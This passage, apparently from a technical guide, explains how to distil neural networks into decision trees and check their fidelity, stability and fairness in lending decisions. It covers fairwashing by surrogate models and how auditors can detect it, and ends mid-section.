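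Eshbaugh's surrogates were all linear equations, including the one that matched the insurance network but predicted actual costs poorly. In another test, the network learned the curve x·sin(x), which is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and the surrogate's R² was about zero. A tree with several thresholds could have followed the curve much better. Low fidelity can therefore mean that the analyst chose the wrong kind of surrogate.

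### Turning a network into an exact tree

A network built from rectified linear units, the max(0, …) units described earlier, has an exactly equivalent tree. Each unit is either on or off for a given applicant, and once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum.

Take a network with two such units. Let d be the applicant's debt payments as a share of income and m the number of missed payments.

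A = max(0, d − 0.4)

B = max(0, d + 0.2m − 0.5)

estimated risk = 0.05 + 1.5A + B

An equivalent tree first tests whether A is on, then whether B is on. Each leaf contains a formula instead of a single number.

| d > 0.4? | d + 0.2m > 0.5? | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 1.5d − 0.55 |
| No | Yes | d + 0.2m − 0.45 |
| Yes | Yes | 2.5d + 0.2m − 1.05 |

Ana has a debt ratio of 0.46 and one missed payment, so both units are on and her risk is 1.15 + 0.2 − 1.05 = 0.30. The tree and the network always give the same answer.

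The difficulty is the number of on/off patterns, which can double with each extra unit, so 40 units allow up to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Many of these patterns may be impossible. If the 40 units are in one layer and the network has only two inputs, each unit divides applicants along a straight line, and 40 lines can divide a plane into at most 821 regions, so at most 821 patterns can occur. With 20 inputs, however, the limit is more than 600 billion.

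*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* avoids most of this growth by building only the paths that cases in the training data follow. A tree built from 1,000 past loans has at most 1,000 complete paths, and the software can add another if a new applicant doesn't fit any of them. The researchers estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes, compared with 6 × 10⁴⁹ years for an earlier exact method, but could need up to 630 gigabytes of memory.

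But with 40 units and 20 inputs, Ana's path would still have 40 tests, each with up to 20 weights. The researchers therefore use the tree to calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction.

Exact trees can also help check software. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts networks that control simple simulated machines into trees. The algorithm leaves out branches that no input can reach, and the paper proves that the tree's size grows only polynomially with the width of the network's widest hidden layer. Proving that a controller behaved correctly was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network on one task, and twice as fast on another. The network would still run the machine, so the tree has to match it exactly, but only a computer has to read the tree.

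### Why a small ordinary tree loses something

An ordinary tree can test only one input at a time, so it has to approximate a slanted boundary with steps. For example, a network might refuse any applicant whose two scores, x and y, add up to more than 1. Suppose each score lies between 0 and 1, and applicants are spread evenly over all combinations. A tree could divide x into equal bands and set one threshold on y in each band.

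| Bands | Tests in the tree | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 95% |
| 25 | 49 | 99% |
| 250 | 499 | 99.9% |

The first nine tests remove most of the disagreement between the tree and the network. After that, cutting the remaining disagreement by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many tests. As with the debt ratio, a single test would be enough if the analyst supplied x + y as an input.

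A tree of unlimited size can match the network exactly, but it may be too large to explain the network's decisions. In *LIMEtree* (2020), which explains image classifiers with surrogate trees, the trees reached perfect fidelity when the researchers set no limit on depth. They had expected this, because such a tree can have a separate leaf for every data point. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the size of the tree is reported with it.

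Across published studies, a tree's size is a poor predictor of its fidelity to the network. The table combines the results already described for TREPAN and tree regularisation with those for a power-grid controller from *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026).

| What the network predicts or decides | Study | Tests in the tree | Agreement |
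|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a ventilator | Wu and colleagues | 7 | 90% |
| Promoters in DNA | Craven and Shavlik | 9.2 | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions of DNA | Craven and Shavlik | 10.0 | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | Craven and Shavlik | 11.2 | 95.9% |
| Heart disease | Craven and Shavlik | 11.8 | 94.1% |
| Death in hospital | Wu and colleagues | 13 | 81% |
| How to reconfigure a power grid | Dmitruka and Freivalds | 99 | 78.3% |

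The largest tree has the lowest agreement, but its task was also the hardest, because the controller chooses among many possible actions while the other models mostly give yes/no answers. When the comparison allowed the top three actions instead of only the first, the two models' choices matched in 99.9% of cases. To isolate the effect of size, an analyst has to grow trees of several sizes from the same network and plot fidelity against size. If fidelity is still rising steeply at the largest size that people can read, a small tree is probably the wrong choice for that network.

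A larger student can match the network less closely than a smaller one. Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained a random forest with about 190,000 nodes, and it matched the network's first choice only 63.3% of the time. They suspect the cause was the labels, which they made by drawing three actions at random from the network's probabilities for each situation. The forest may have averaged the inconsistent labels, while the smaller tree predicted the most common one.

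### When a small, faithful tree exists

Some networks may have learned a function that a small tree can express exactly. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies when an algorithm can find that tree efficiently. It defines error as the chance that the distilled tree and the network disagree on a random case, which is one minus the fidelity.

If the analyst can only send cases to the network and record its answers, finding the tree is NP-hard in general. Boix-Adserà avoids this difficulty by looking inside the network and assuming that it has the linear representation property. This property means that for every partial path in the hidden tree, some weighted sum of the network's unit outputs equals 1 for cases that follow that path and 0 for all others. In a network that had learned the loan tree, one such sum would pick out applicants with large debts, and another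 would pick out those who also had a missed payment.

The algorithm starts with all paths of one test. For each path, it fits a linear probe, a weighted sum meant to pick out the cases that follow that path. It keeps the paths for which a probe works, extends each by one more test, and repeats the process. It then combines the paths it kept into the tree that agrees with the network most often. When the inputs are independent yes/no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and the size of the tree. For other data, it also grows with 2 to the power of the depth, which is only 32 for a tree of depth 5.

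Boix-Adserà tested this on networks he had trained to reproduce random trees with 100 yes/no inputs. At depth 5, the recovered trees were right on an average of 74% of inputs when the algorithm kept the ten best paths at each step, and on 99.4% when it kept 1,000. The larger search fitted about 540,000 probes, while checking every possible path would have required nearly 2.5 billion probes.

These networks were ideal test cases because they were designed so that a small tree was the correct answer. A network trained on real loans may not have learned anything close to a small tree. Some simple rules can't be written as a small tree. For example, to tell whether an odd number of 20 yes/no facts are true, a tree must test every fact on every path, which takes more than a million leaves. A follow-up, *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*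 (2026), proves that repeating a simple tree in a loop can produce a function that no tree of polynomial size can represent. The distillation method also needs access to the network's internal values, which rules it out for most vendor products.

Another of Boix-Adserà's results is more encouraging for someone with few cases. Whenever arbitrarily close copies are possible, the number of cases needed to find a good one grows only as

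log(1/δ) ÷ ε

where ε is the disagreement the analyst will tolerate and δ is the chance of failing to achieve it. A reviewer can use similar arithmetic to check a finished tree. If a tree disagreed with the network on 1% of applicants, it would have only about a 5% chance of agreeing on 300 chosen at random. So if a reviewer finds no disagreement in 300 fresh cases, the true rate is probably below 1%.

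### What to do about the disagreements

In the example, the lender's tree and network still disagree on 80 applicants. The first thing to try is enlarging the tree by adding a test to the leaf with the most disagreements. Suppose the analyst examines the 180 applicants with large debts and no missed payments, and finds that 50 of them had applied for several other loans that month. The network refused 40 of these 50 and only 5 of the other 130. Adding a test for recent loan applications to that leaf raises fidelity from 92% to 95% and reduces the number of unexplained refusals from 60 to 20. The analyst then needs to confirm the improvement on new applicants, because the test was chosen to fit these ones.

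*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) automates this for a tree that learns from a teacher, a language model supervising another system. The tree starts with short rules. When the teacher's answer contradicts a rule, the software splits the rule at the first fact on which the two cases differ. The software relies on a rule only after the teacher has confirmed it in more than one episode. If the teacher keeps contradicting a rule, the software sends cases that fall under it back to the teacher.

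A hospital or lender that trains its own network can instead use tree regularisation, where a heavier penalty brings fidelity close to 100% but lowers accuracy somewhat. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* leaves the user to decide how much fidelity is best.

To handle the remaining disagreements, the lender can run both models on every application and refer the case to a person when the outputs differ. At 15 minutes per case, reviewing the original 80 would take 20 hours, and reviewing the 50 left after the extra test would take 12.5. The reviewer should look at the application and supporting records, since the two conflicting outputs alone are little help. If she refuses the applicant, the notice should give the reasons she relied on. Comparing the outputs catches cases where the tree provides no explanation for the network's decision, but not those where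 both models reject an applicant for different reasons.

A stricter policy is to refuse people only when both the tree and the network do. In the original example, the lender would refuse 140 applicants instead of 200. Each of them would have a path ending in a refusal, and any change that moved them to an "approve" leaf would get them the loan. The path would therefore give real reasons for the refusal, though it wouldn't describe the network's part in the decision.

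Finally, the lender can retire the network and use the tree to make decisions. The disagreements then no longer affect the explanations, but they do affect how many loans go bad. To find out which model's decisions are better, the lender can look at past borrowers whom the tree would approve and the network would refuse. With a limit of 20%, it should prefer the tree's decision if a smaller share of them defaulted. If 9 out of 60 did (15%), approving them was worthwhile and the network's refusals would have cost the lender money. If 18 did (30%), the network captured a useful pattern that the tree missed. With only 60 borrowers, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a rate near 20% would not show which model is better. Past borrowers may also be less likely to default than the applicants the lender turned away.

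## Checking whether the tree's reasons are stable

A surrogate tree can agree with the network on almost every applicant and still give the wrong reasons for the network's decisions. When two inputs usually go together, a tree can match the network by testing either one, and chance may determine which one it tests. An analyst can measure the effect of chance by growing the tree again and comparing which inputs the two trees test. A separate problem is that a lender could grow many trees and show only the one that makes the lender look best.

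### Two trees with different reasons

Carla earns $28,000 a year and lives in the north of her city, where most people have low incomes. The lender's network refuses 200 of the 1,000 people who apply that month, including Carla. One analyst distils the network into a tree that tests only whether income is below $30,000. A second analyst gives the network a different sample of applications to score, and gets a tree that tests only whether the postcode is in the north.

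| Income | Postcode | Applicants | Network refuses | Income tree | Postcode tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | North | 180 | 180 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Under $30,000 | Elsewhere | 20 | 10 | Refuse | Approve |
| $30,000 or more | North | 20 | 10 | Approve | Refuse |
| $30,000 or more | Elsewhere | 780 | 0 | Approve | Approve |

Each tree agrees with the network on 980 of the 1,000 applicants, so both have a fidelity of 98%. Each also matches it on 190 of the 200 refusals and 790 of the 800 approvals. But one tree gives Carla's low income as the reason for her refusal, and the other gives her postcode. The trees differ in the same way for the other 179 people in the first row.

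If the real reason is her income, Carla can apply again after a pay rise. If it is her postcode, a pay rise won't help, and the lender may be discriminating, because where people live is often closely related to their race.

Fidelity can't show which input the network used because it compares only outputs. The two trees give the same output for 960 of the applicants, and they match the network equally often on the other 40 because it refused half of each mixed group.

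Even an explanation with perfect fidelity can rely on the wrong inputs, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* In their example, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The model outputs "yes" when x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation outputs "yes" when x₁ is at least 0. Their outputs always match, but the explanation relies entirely on an input that the model ignores.

They also work out what happens when the link between inputs is looser. Suppose a model uses race. There is then an explanation without race whose disagreement with the model is at most

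L + 2r + a

L is the share of cases on which the best readable explanation that may use race disagrees with the original model. The best model without race disagrees with the original on a share r of cases, and a is the extra disagreement from keeping race out of a readable explanation of that second model. There is then an explanation that never mentions race and disagrees with the original on at most L + 2r + a of cases. If L is 2%, r is 1% and a is 0.5%, that limit is 4.5%, so the explanation's fidelity is at least 95.5%.

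### Changing one input at a time

The earlier check for a real reason, changing a fact and running the network again, can show which input matters for Carla.

| Application | Network's estimate of default |
|---|---|
| Carla's real application | 31% |
| Income changed to $60,000 | 31% |
| Postcode changed to the south | 12% |

With a limit of 20%, her postcode decided the outcome. This network uses postcode, debts and time in the current job, but not income, which is why it approved a few people in the north with long-standing jobs and refused a few elsewhere with heavy debts. The lender should repeat the test on the other refused applicants, since the network may rely on different facts for different people.

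Few people in the north earn $60,000, so the edited application may be as unrealistic as some of TREPAN's invented ones. Trying several plausible incomes is safer than trying one extreme value. The network may also get the same information from more than one input. If the form records the distance to the nearest branch, changing the postcode alone might have little effect even if the network relies heavily on location, so the lender should change both together.

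### Growing the tree again

To see how much the reasons depend on chance, an analyst can distil the same network repeatedly:

1. Draw a new sample of applications in the same way as before, and have the network score them.
2. Grow a new tree with the same settings, and repeat until there are at least 20 trees.
3. Measure every tree's fidelity on the same set of real applications.
4. Compare the tests at the roots, which apply to everyone.
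5. Run the same refused applicants through all the trees, and compare the reasons each person gets.

Suppose all 20 trees have a fidelity of about 98%, but 12 test income at the root and eight test postcode. If the lender picked two of them at random, the chance that both would give Carla the same reason is

(12 × 11 + 8 × 7) ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.49

The analyst should first compare which inputs the trees test, because small differences in thresholds matter less. For example, trees that divide applicants at $30,000 and $30,500 give nearly everyone the same reason.

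*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a similar stability score for explanations of single cases. It treats each explanation as a list of weights, one for each input, and averages the cosine similarity between the lists from different samples. The similarity is 1 if two lists give the inputs the same relative weights, and 0 if they have no inputs in common. If we give a weight of 1 to the input that each of the 20 trees uses for Carla, her score is again 0.49. A second score, regularity, compares a person's explanation with those of the most similar people in the data. Carla's regularity would be low if the reason for her decision was income and the reason for a nearly identical applicant's was postcode.

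Stable reasons can still be wrong. If income separated the network's refusals from its approvals slightly better than postcode in every sample, all 20 trees would test income, even though this network doesn't use it. The analyst therefore needs to test the network by changing its inputs, as well as regrow the tree.

### How many cases make a test stable

A tree-building algorithm picks the test that does best on its sample, so if two tests are nearly tied, a new sample can change which one it picks. If the test at the root changes, so does everything below it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, address this by having the teacher score more invented cases until the choice of test is unlikely to change.

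Suppose the best test beats the runner-up by d on Gini impurity in a sample of n cases, and s is the standard deviation of this difference for a single case. The result in a new sample of the same size will vary around d with a standard error of s√(2/n), where the 2 allows for random error in both samples. To be 90% sure that the new sample would favour the same test, the analyst needs

d > 1.28 × s × √(2/n)

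If d is 0.002 and s is 0.1, this takes about 8,200 cases. If d is 0.0002, it takes about 820,000, because a lead one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many cases.

Zhou and colleagues compare the leading test with every rival and add up the chances that each rival would beat it in a new sample. If the total is above 10%, the algorithm estimates how many cases it needs and draws more. It stops at 500,000 cases per test, even if it is still uncertain which test is best.

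They distilled random forests into trees of depth 5, growing 100 trees for each of eight datasets. For comparison, they grew another 100 from fixed-size samples nine times as large as the training data. The table counts two trees as different if any test or threshold differs.

| Dataset | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Copies of the most common adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
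| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate simulations | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

On five datasets, the fixed samples never produced the same tree twice. Fidelity scores did not reflect this instability. On the datasets with two outcomes, both kinds of tree agreed with the forest more than 80% of the time at almost any cut-off, with no significant difference between them. In a simulated example, raising the limit from 10,000 to a million cases per test made all 100 attempts produce the same tree structure, but fidelity barely changed from about 95%.

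Most of the improvement seems to come from the larger samples. For the depression questionnaire, the fixed sample had 4,500 cases for the whole tree, while the adaptive method could use 500,000 for a single test. Zhou and colleagues expect a fixed sample with at least as many cases at every node to give similar results. The count also exaggerates how often the reasons differ, because trees with slightly different thresholds are counted as different.

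A tree can be unstable even when each of its tests is fairly stable. A full tree of depth 5 has 31 tests, and if each independently has a 95% chance of reappearing, all 31 reappear only about 20% of the time. A refused applicant's path includes only five of those tests, so the reasons for her refusal may be more stable than the whole tree.

The method deals only with randomness in the invented cases. Zhou and colleagues did not examine whether training the teacher network on different records would produce a different tree. A lender can check this by retraining its network on random resamples of its past loans, distilling each version, and comparing the resulting trees.

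How much instability matters depends on what the tree is used for. Zhou and colleagues accept that a tree that has replaced the network can explain its own predictions, even if its structure is partly due to chance. But choosing the postcode tree instead of the income tree would reverse the decision for 40 applicants, who might reasonably object that their loans depended on which sample the analyst happened to draw. If the network still makes the decisions, people can't learn much about it from the tree's reasons unless those reasons are reproducible.

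### Listing the trees that are almost as good

Regrowing a tree reveals only some of the alternatives. Researchers can instead look for every tree that is almost as good as the best one, as Babbar and colleagues did with the FICO data. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) includes every tree up to a chosen depth that satisfies

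tree's score ≤ (1 + ε) × best tree's score

As with optimal sparse trees, the score usually combines mistakes with a penalty for each leaf, and lower is better. An analyst can count disagreements with a network instead of mistakes. Carla's income and postcode trees each have 20 disagreements and two leaves, so with a penalty of 10 per leaf, both score 40. If 40 is the best possible score and ε is 5%, the limit is 42. A tree with 11 disagreements and three leaves scores 41, so it also belongs to the set.

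Finding the whole set is even harder than finding one optimal tree. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, PRAXIS, that quickly builds a good tree below each possible test and drops the test if that tree's score is over the limit. PRAXIS usually finds almost the whole set and is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* also describes a common shortcut, regrowing trees on random resamples of the data. Earlier studies found that this misses many members of the set, whether the algorithm is greedy or searches for the best tree. So even if income is Carla's reason in all 20 regrown trees, there may still be an equally faithful tree that tests postcode.

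Most earlier methods also considered only a few thresholds for each numeric input, often three. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) shows that an analyst using so few thresholds can miss many good trees, important inputs, and cases on which good trees disagree. If the only income thresholds were $20,000, $50,000 and $80,000, the analyst would not find Carla's income tree.

The new method uses the order of the values to search every threshold without testing each one. Suppose the best tree that splits income at $30,000 scores ten points over the limit. Moving the threshold past one applicant can improve the score by at most one point, so the algorithm can skip every threshold with fewer than ten applicants between it and $30,000. Approximate versions had a median speedup of 270 times and still found nearly all the trees.

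Explanations of single cases have the same problem. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) noted in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that many simple local models can explain the same case almost equally well. For many problems, they could reduce hundreds of these models to as few as five and still follow the original model closely. A small set like this is easier to read, but other sets might do just as well.

If a lender wants a tree to make its decisions, having many good trees is useful because it can choose the fairest one, or one that uses only facts it is willing to defend using. If the network still makes the decisions and the tree only explains them, choosing the fairest tree makes the decisions look fairer without changing how the lender treats anyone.

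### Choosing a tree that looks fair

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, even though being in the favoured group would also have been enough. She would then have little reason to suspect discrimination or contest the decision.

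In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the title term as creating the false impression that an unfair model is fair. They trained random forests on two datasets and searched for readable surrogates that imitated the forests' predictions but looked fairer. The surrogates were rule lists, which are equivalent to decision trees with a leaf on one side of every test. The gap in the table is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a given prediction.

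| Prediction | Groups compared by | Gap in the forest | Gap in the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Gender | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending within two years | Race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

A reviewer might be suspicious of the second surrogate because of its low fidelity, but could easily accept the first. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input in the income forest and the least important in its surrogate. For each of the 2,634 women whom the forest had predicted to have low incomes, the researchers also found a rule list that gave the same prediction but showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

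A surrogate tree can greatly understate the gap between two groups' refusal rates even when it rarely disagrees with the network. Suppose the network refuses 30% of women and 17% of men, while the tree refuses 24% and 18%. The gap is 13 points in the network but 6 in the tree, and the tree needs to disagree with the network on only 6% of women and 1% of men to produce this difference. With equal numbers of men and women, its fidelity could be 96.5%. An auditor who has the network's own decisions can calculate the 13-point gap directly, without a tree.

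A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions as surrogates for four kinds of opaque model, including deep networks, on four datasets. The logistic regressions could be less than half as unfair as the model they explained, with fidelity above 90% on credit card defaults, 92% on income, 96% on bank marketing and 81% on reoffending. The credit result is less alarming than it sounds, because the network's predicted default rates for men and women differed by only about 3 percentage points.

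The 2019 study found slightly lower fidelity on people outside the group the surrogate was meant to explain, which suggested a way to catch a misleading surrogate. In the follow-up, the drop was usually too small to be useful. Updating the model would not necessarily expose a misleading surrogate either. One surrogate agreed with its network on 95% of cases, and with three other models trained for the same task on 93% to 95%.

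Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the smallest and largest gaps among all surrogates with a given fidelity. If every surrogate with 95% fidelity has a gap of 12 to 14 points, the lender has little room to choose a flattering one. If the gaps range from 3 to 14 points, a small gap in the lender's tree is weak evidence that its network is fair.

### How explanations affect trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether people with relevant knowledge would notice a misleading explanation. They asked 47 law students, all somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and to include previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

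The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two facts the students wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
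| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are imprecise, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written comments also suggest that race and gender drove their answers. This happened even though they had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

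The other six students could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. The test was very small, but it suggests that people judge a model better when they can ask their own questions than when they see only an explanation someone else chose.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor can't rule out fairwashing by reading the lender's tree and checking its fidelity. She needs to be able to run the network on applications she chooses. She should first run it on a sample of past applications and compare the results with the lender's recorded decisions, to check that the lender uses this network.

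Without relying on any tree, she can then measure the network's refusal rates for different groups and change one input at a time to see which facts affect its decisions. To find out whether the lender's tree is a fair summary, she should draw her own sample, grow her own trees from it, and compare them with the lender's.

One independent tree isn't enough to check the lender's, because two honest analysts can easily grow trees with different tests. Suppose the auditor grows 100 trees of about the same size and fidelity as the lender's, and the gap in refusal rates between men and women ranges from 10 to 14 percentage points across them. If the lender's tree shows a gap of 6 points, she has good reason to ask how the lender chose it. If it shows 11 points but tests postcode where most of her trees test income, the difference may be innocent, and changing those two inputs to the network will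 show which tree better reflects how it decides.

A lender can make this easier by choosing the tree's size and settings and the number of scored cases before growing it. The lender should also keep every tree it grows and record why it chose the one it uses.

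## Reading a decision path as an explanation

When a tree makes the decisions itself, the path is a true record of how the lender reached a decision, but it can be a poor explanation. It may include tests that had no effect on the outcome and facts that counted in the applicant's favour. It also doesn't directly show what she could change to get the loan.

### Tests that make no difference

Suppose another lender uses a tree with only two tests. It refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than six months, then refuses anyone else who missed a payment in the past year, and approves the rest. Ana has been in her job for three years and missed a payment, so her path is "at least six months in the job, and a missed payment". The job test is redundant for Ana, because this lender refuses everyone with a missed payment, including people in new jobs. If the lender copied the path into a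 letter, Ana would read that she was refused partly because she had been in her job for at least six months.

The same thing happens in the first figure of the 1984 book that introduced CART, a tree that classes heart-attack patients as high-risk or low-risk. Patients are high-risk if their systolic blood pressure fell to 91 or below in the first 24 hours. If it stayed above 91, patients aged 62 or younger are low-risk. Older patients are high-risk if they have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat, and low-risk if they don't. The path to "high risk" for an older patient with a fast heartbeat therefore includes "blood pressure above 91", although lower blood pressure would have given the same result. A doctor might waste time wondering why a reassuring measurement is listed among the reasons for concern.

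### Sufficient reasons

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, measure this problem by comparing paths with sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the applicant's other facts are, and that no longer guarantees it if we remove any one of them. If f is the tree, v is the applicant and c is her decision, a set of inputs S guarantees the decision when

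xᵢ = vᵢ for every input i in S ⇒ f(x) = c

holds for every possible applicant x. With the two-test tree, Ana's missed payment is a sufficient reason on its own. With the original loan tree, she needs both facts on her path, since changing either one could lead to approval. None of the four paths in that tree has a redundant test.

Izza and colleagues also define a version that uses the ranges on the path instead of exact values. It helps Ana more to know that the lender refuses people with a missed payment when their debt payments are over 40% of income than to know that it refuses them when those payments are exactly 46%.

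A simple algorithm finds a sufficient reason:

1. Start with all the facts on the path.
2. Let one of them take any value, and look for a leaf with a different decision that the applicant could now reach.
3. If there is one, put the fact back. If there isn't, leave it out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other facts.

In the two-test tree, changing Ana's time in her job can only lead to another leaf marked "refuse", so the algorithm leaves that fact out of the explanation. Changing her payment record can lead to a leaf marked "approve", so the algorithm keeps the missed payment. Izza and colleagues removed the redundant facts from a whole tree of depth 6 or less in an average of 0.06 seconds.

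The algorithm can find different reasons depending on the order in which it tries the facts, and the reason it finds may not be the shortest. Finding the shortest is NP-hard in general, but a path with six facts has only 64 possible subsets, so a computer can check them all.

### How common redundant tests are

Izza and colleagues grew trees on 67 public datasets. The table shows some of their results for a program designed to produce readable trees, with depth limited to 6.

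| Dataset | Paths in tree | Paths with redundant facts | Average share of redundant facts on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 25% |
| German credit | 13 | 38% | 29% |
| Heart disease | 22 | 36% | 22% |
| Income over $50,000 | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| Reoffending | 53 | 28% | 18% |
| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | – |

Across all the datasets, an average of 32% of paths had redundant facts, compared with 47% for another program that grew deeper trees. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 trees from textbooks and other publications, and every one had at least one such path.

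Even the best small tree can have paths that include redundant facts. One optimal sparse tree for predicting reoffending has only five paths, but three of them include such facts. For example, it predicts that people aged 25 or under with two previous offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. The absence of juvenile crimes is redundant because the tree makes the same prediction for people who have a juvenile record but are otherwise the same.

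For some policies, redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten problems. An applicant whose only problem is tested last will have a path of ten tests, nine of which she passed, and reordering the tests only changes which applicants get the long path.

The difference can be very large in deep trees. On one thyroid dataset, Izza and colleagues reduced a path of 40 tests to five or six facts. Part of that reduction probably comes from combining repeated tests on the same input, since a path can test whether a measurement is above 10 and later whether it is above 15.

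Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if being interpretable means giving short explanations. This seems too harsh for small trees. In the lending tree, a redundant path has one or two unnecessary facts on average, and software can remove them almost instantly. But a lender that copies paths straight into its letters will often include facts that weren't needed for the decision.

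Removing a redundant test preserves the decision but can change the estimated risk. In the two-test tree, people in new jobs might default 24% of the time, and people in older jobs with a missed payment 30% of the time. The lender refuses both groups. If it used the leaves to set interest rates, the two groups would pay different rates, and time in the job would be part of the explanation again.

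### What decided it and what would change it

Daniel applies to Ana's lender, which uses the original three-test tree. Like Ana, he spends 46% of his income on debt payments and has missed a payment, but he has been in his job for only four months. His path is identical to Ana's, so the lender refuses him too. The table shows which facts would have to change for each of them to reach an "approve" leaf.

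| Approving leaf | Ana would have to change | Daniel would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Large debts, none missed | Missed payment | Missed payment |
| Smaller debts, longer in job | Debts | Debts and time in job |

If Ana reduces her debt payments to 40% of her income, she gets the loan. If Daniel does the same, the lender refuses him again, because he reaches the leaf for people with smaller debts and new jobs, which has a 24% default rate. Daniel can't tell this from his path, because it doesn't include the job test.

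The table also gives the sufficient reasons for each refusal. A set of facts guarantees refusal only if it rules out both approving leaves, so it must include at least one fact from each row. Ana's only sufficient reason is the missed payment together with her debts. Daniel has two sufficient reasons, the missed payment together with his debts and the missed payment together with his new job. Izza and colleagues prove that the same relationship between reasons and changes holds for every tree.

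They prefer reasons that use only facts on the path. This is also safer for a refusal notice, which has to describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender never tested Daniel's time in his job, so his notice should mention only his debts and the missed payment. But any advice about applying again should take the whole tree into account.

### From a path to a refusal notice

To write a notice, the lender first combines repeated tests on the same input and removes redundant ones. It then has to separate the facts that counted against the applicant from those that counted in her favour. One way is to follow how the default rate changes down the path.

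Elena applies with debt payments at 38% of her income, no missed payments and two months in her job. She reaches the same 24% leaf that Daniel would reach if he reduced his debts.

| Applicant | All past borrowers | After the debt test | At the leaf | Reasons for the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10.2% | 18.0% | 30% | Missed payment, then debts |
| Elena | 10.2% | 6.9% | 24% | Time in job |

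Ana's debts raised her estimate by 7.8 percentage points, and her missed payment raised it by 12 more. Elena's modest debts lowered her estimate by 3.3 points before her new job raised it by 17.1, so her notice should give only her time in the job as a reason. These figures depend on the order of the tests, and a tree that tested missed payments first could reverse the ranking of Ana's two reasons. SHAP avoids this dependence by averaging over every order.

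Elena's debts would have stayed in her notice even if the lender had removed redundant tests. If her debts had been above 40% of her income, with everything else the same, she would have reached the leaf with a 12% default rate and got the loan. Her modest debts are therefore part of the sufficient reason for her refusal, even though they lowered her estimated risk. The lender has to check both whether each fact was necessary and whether it counted against her.

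The lender can also tell applicants about the nearest approving leaf, the one they could reach with the smallest change. The tool that State and colleagues developed can search for this change by minimising the distance between the applicant and someone the tree would approve. One version of the distance is

|change in debts| ÷ scale + |change in time in job| ÷ scale + …

where the scales make percentage points and months comparable. With a scale of 10 percentage points for debts and 12 months for the job, Elena's distance is about 0.2 if her debt payments rise just above 40% of income, and 0.33 if she waits four months. The nearest approving leaf therefore suggests that she should borrow more.

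State and colleagues let the user rule out such answers by adding conditions, for example that debts must not rise or that an input must stay the same. The lender should also reconsider the tree, because it halves Elena's predicted risk when her debts rise. The analyst could have prevented this by growing the tree with a monotonic constraint on debts, like those for boosted trees.

Ana can bring her debt payments down to 40% of her income, which would mean cutting them by $240 a month if she earns $4,000. Or she can wait until the payment she missed in March is more than a year old. Cutting her debt payments would take her to a leaf where 96% of past borrowers repaid, and waiting would take her to one where 88% did. State and colleagues' tool can restrict the search to leaves above a chosen level of confidence. If the lender set that level at 95%, the tool would show Ana only the option of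 cutting her debt payments.

This advice can go out of date. If the lender regrows the tree while Ana is paying off her debts, the threshold might fall from 40% to 35%. State and colleagues' tool can search for a change that would satisfy two trees at once, but it can't guarantee that the change will satisfy a future tree. The lender should tell Ana how long its advice is valid, or at least that its rules may change.

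### How well people read trees

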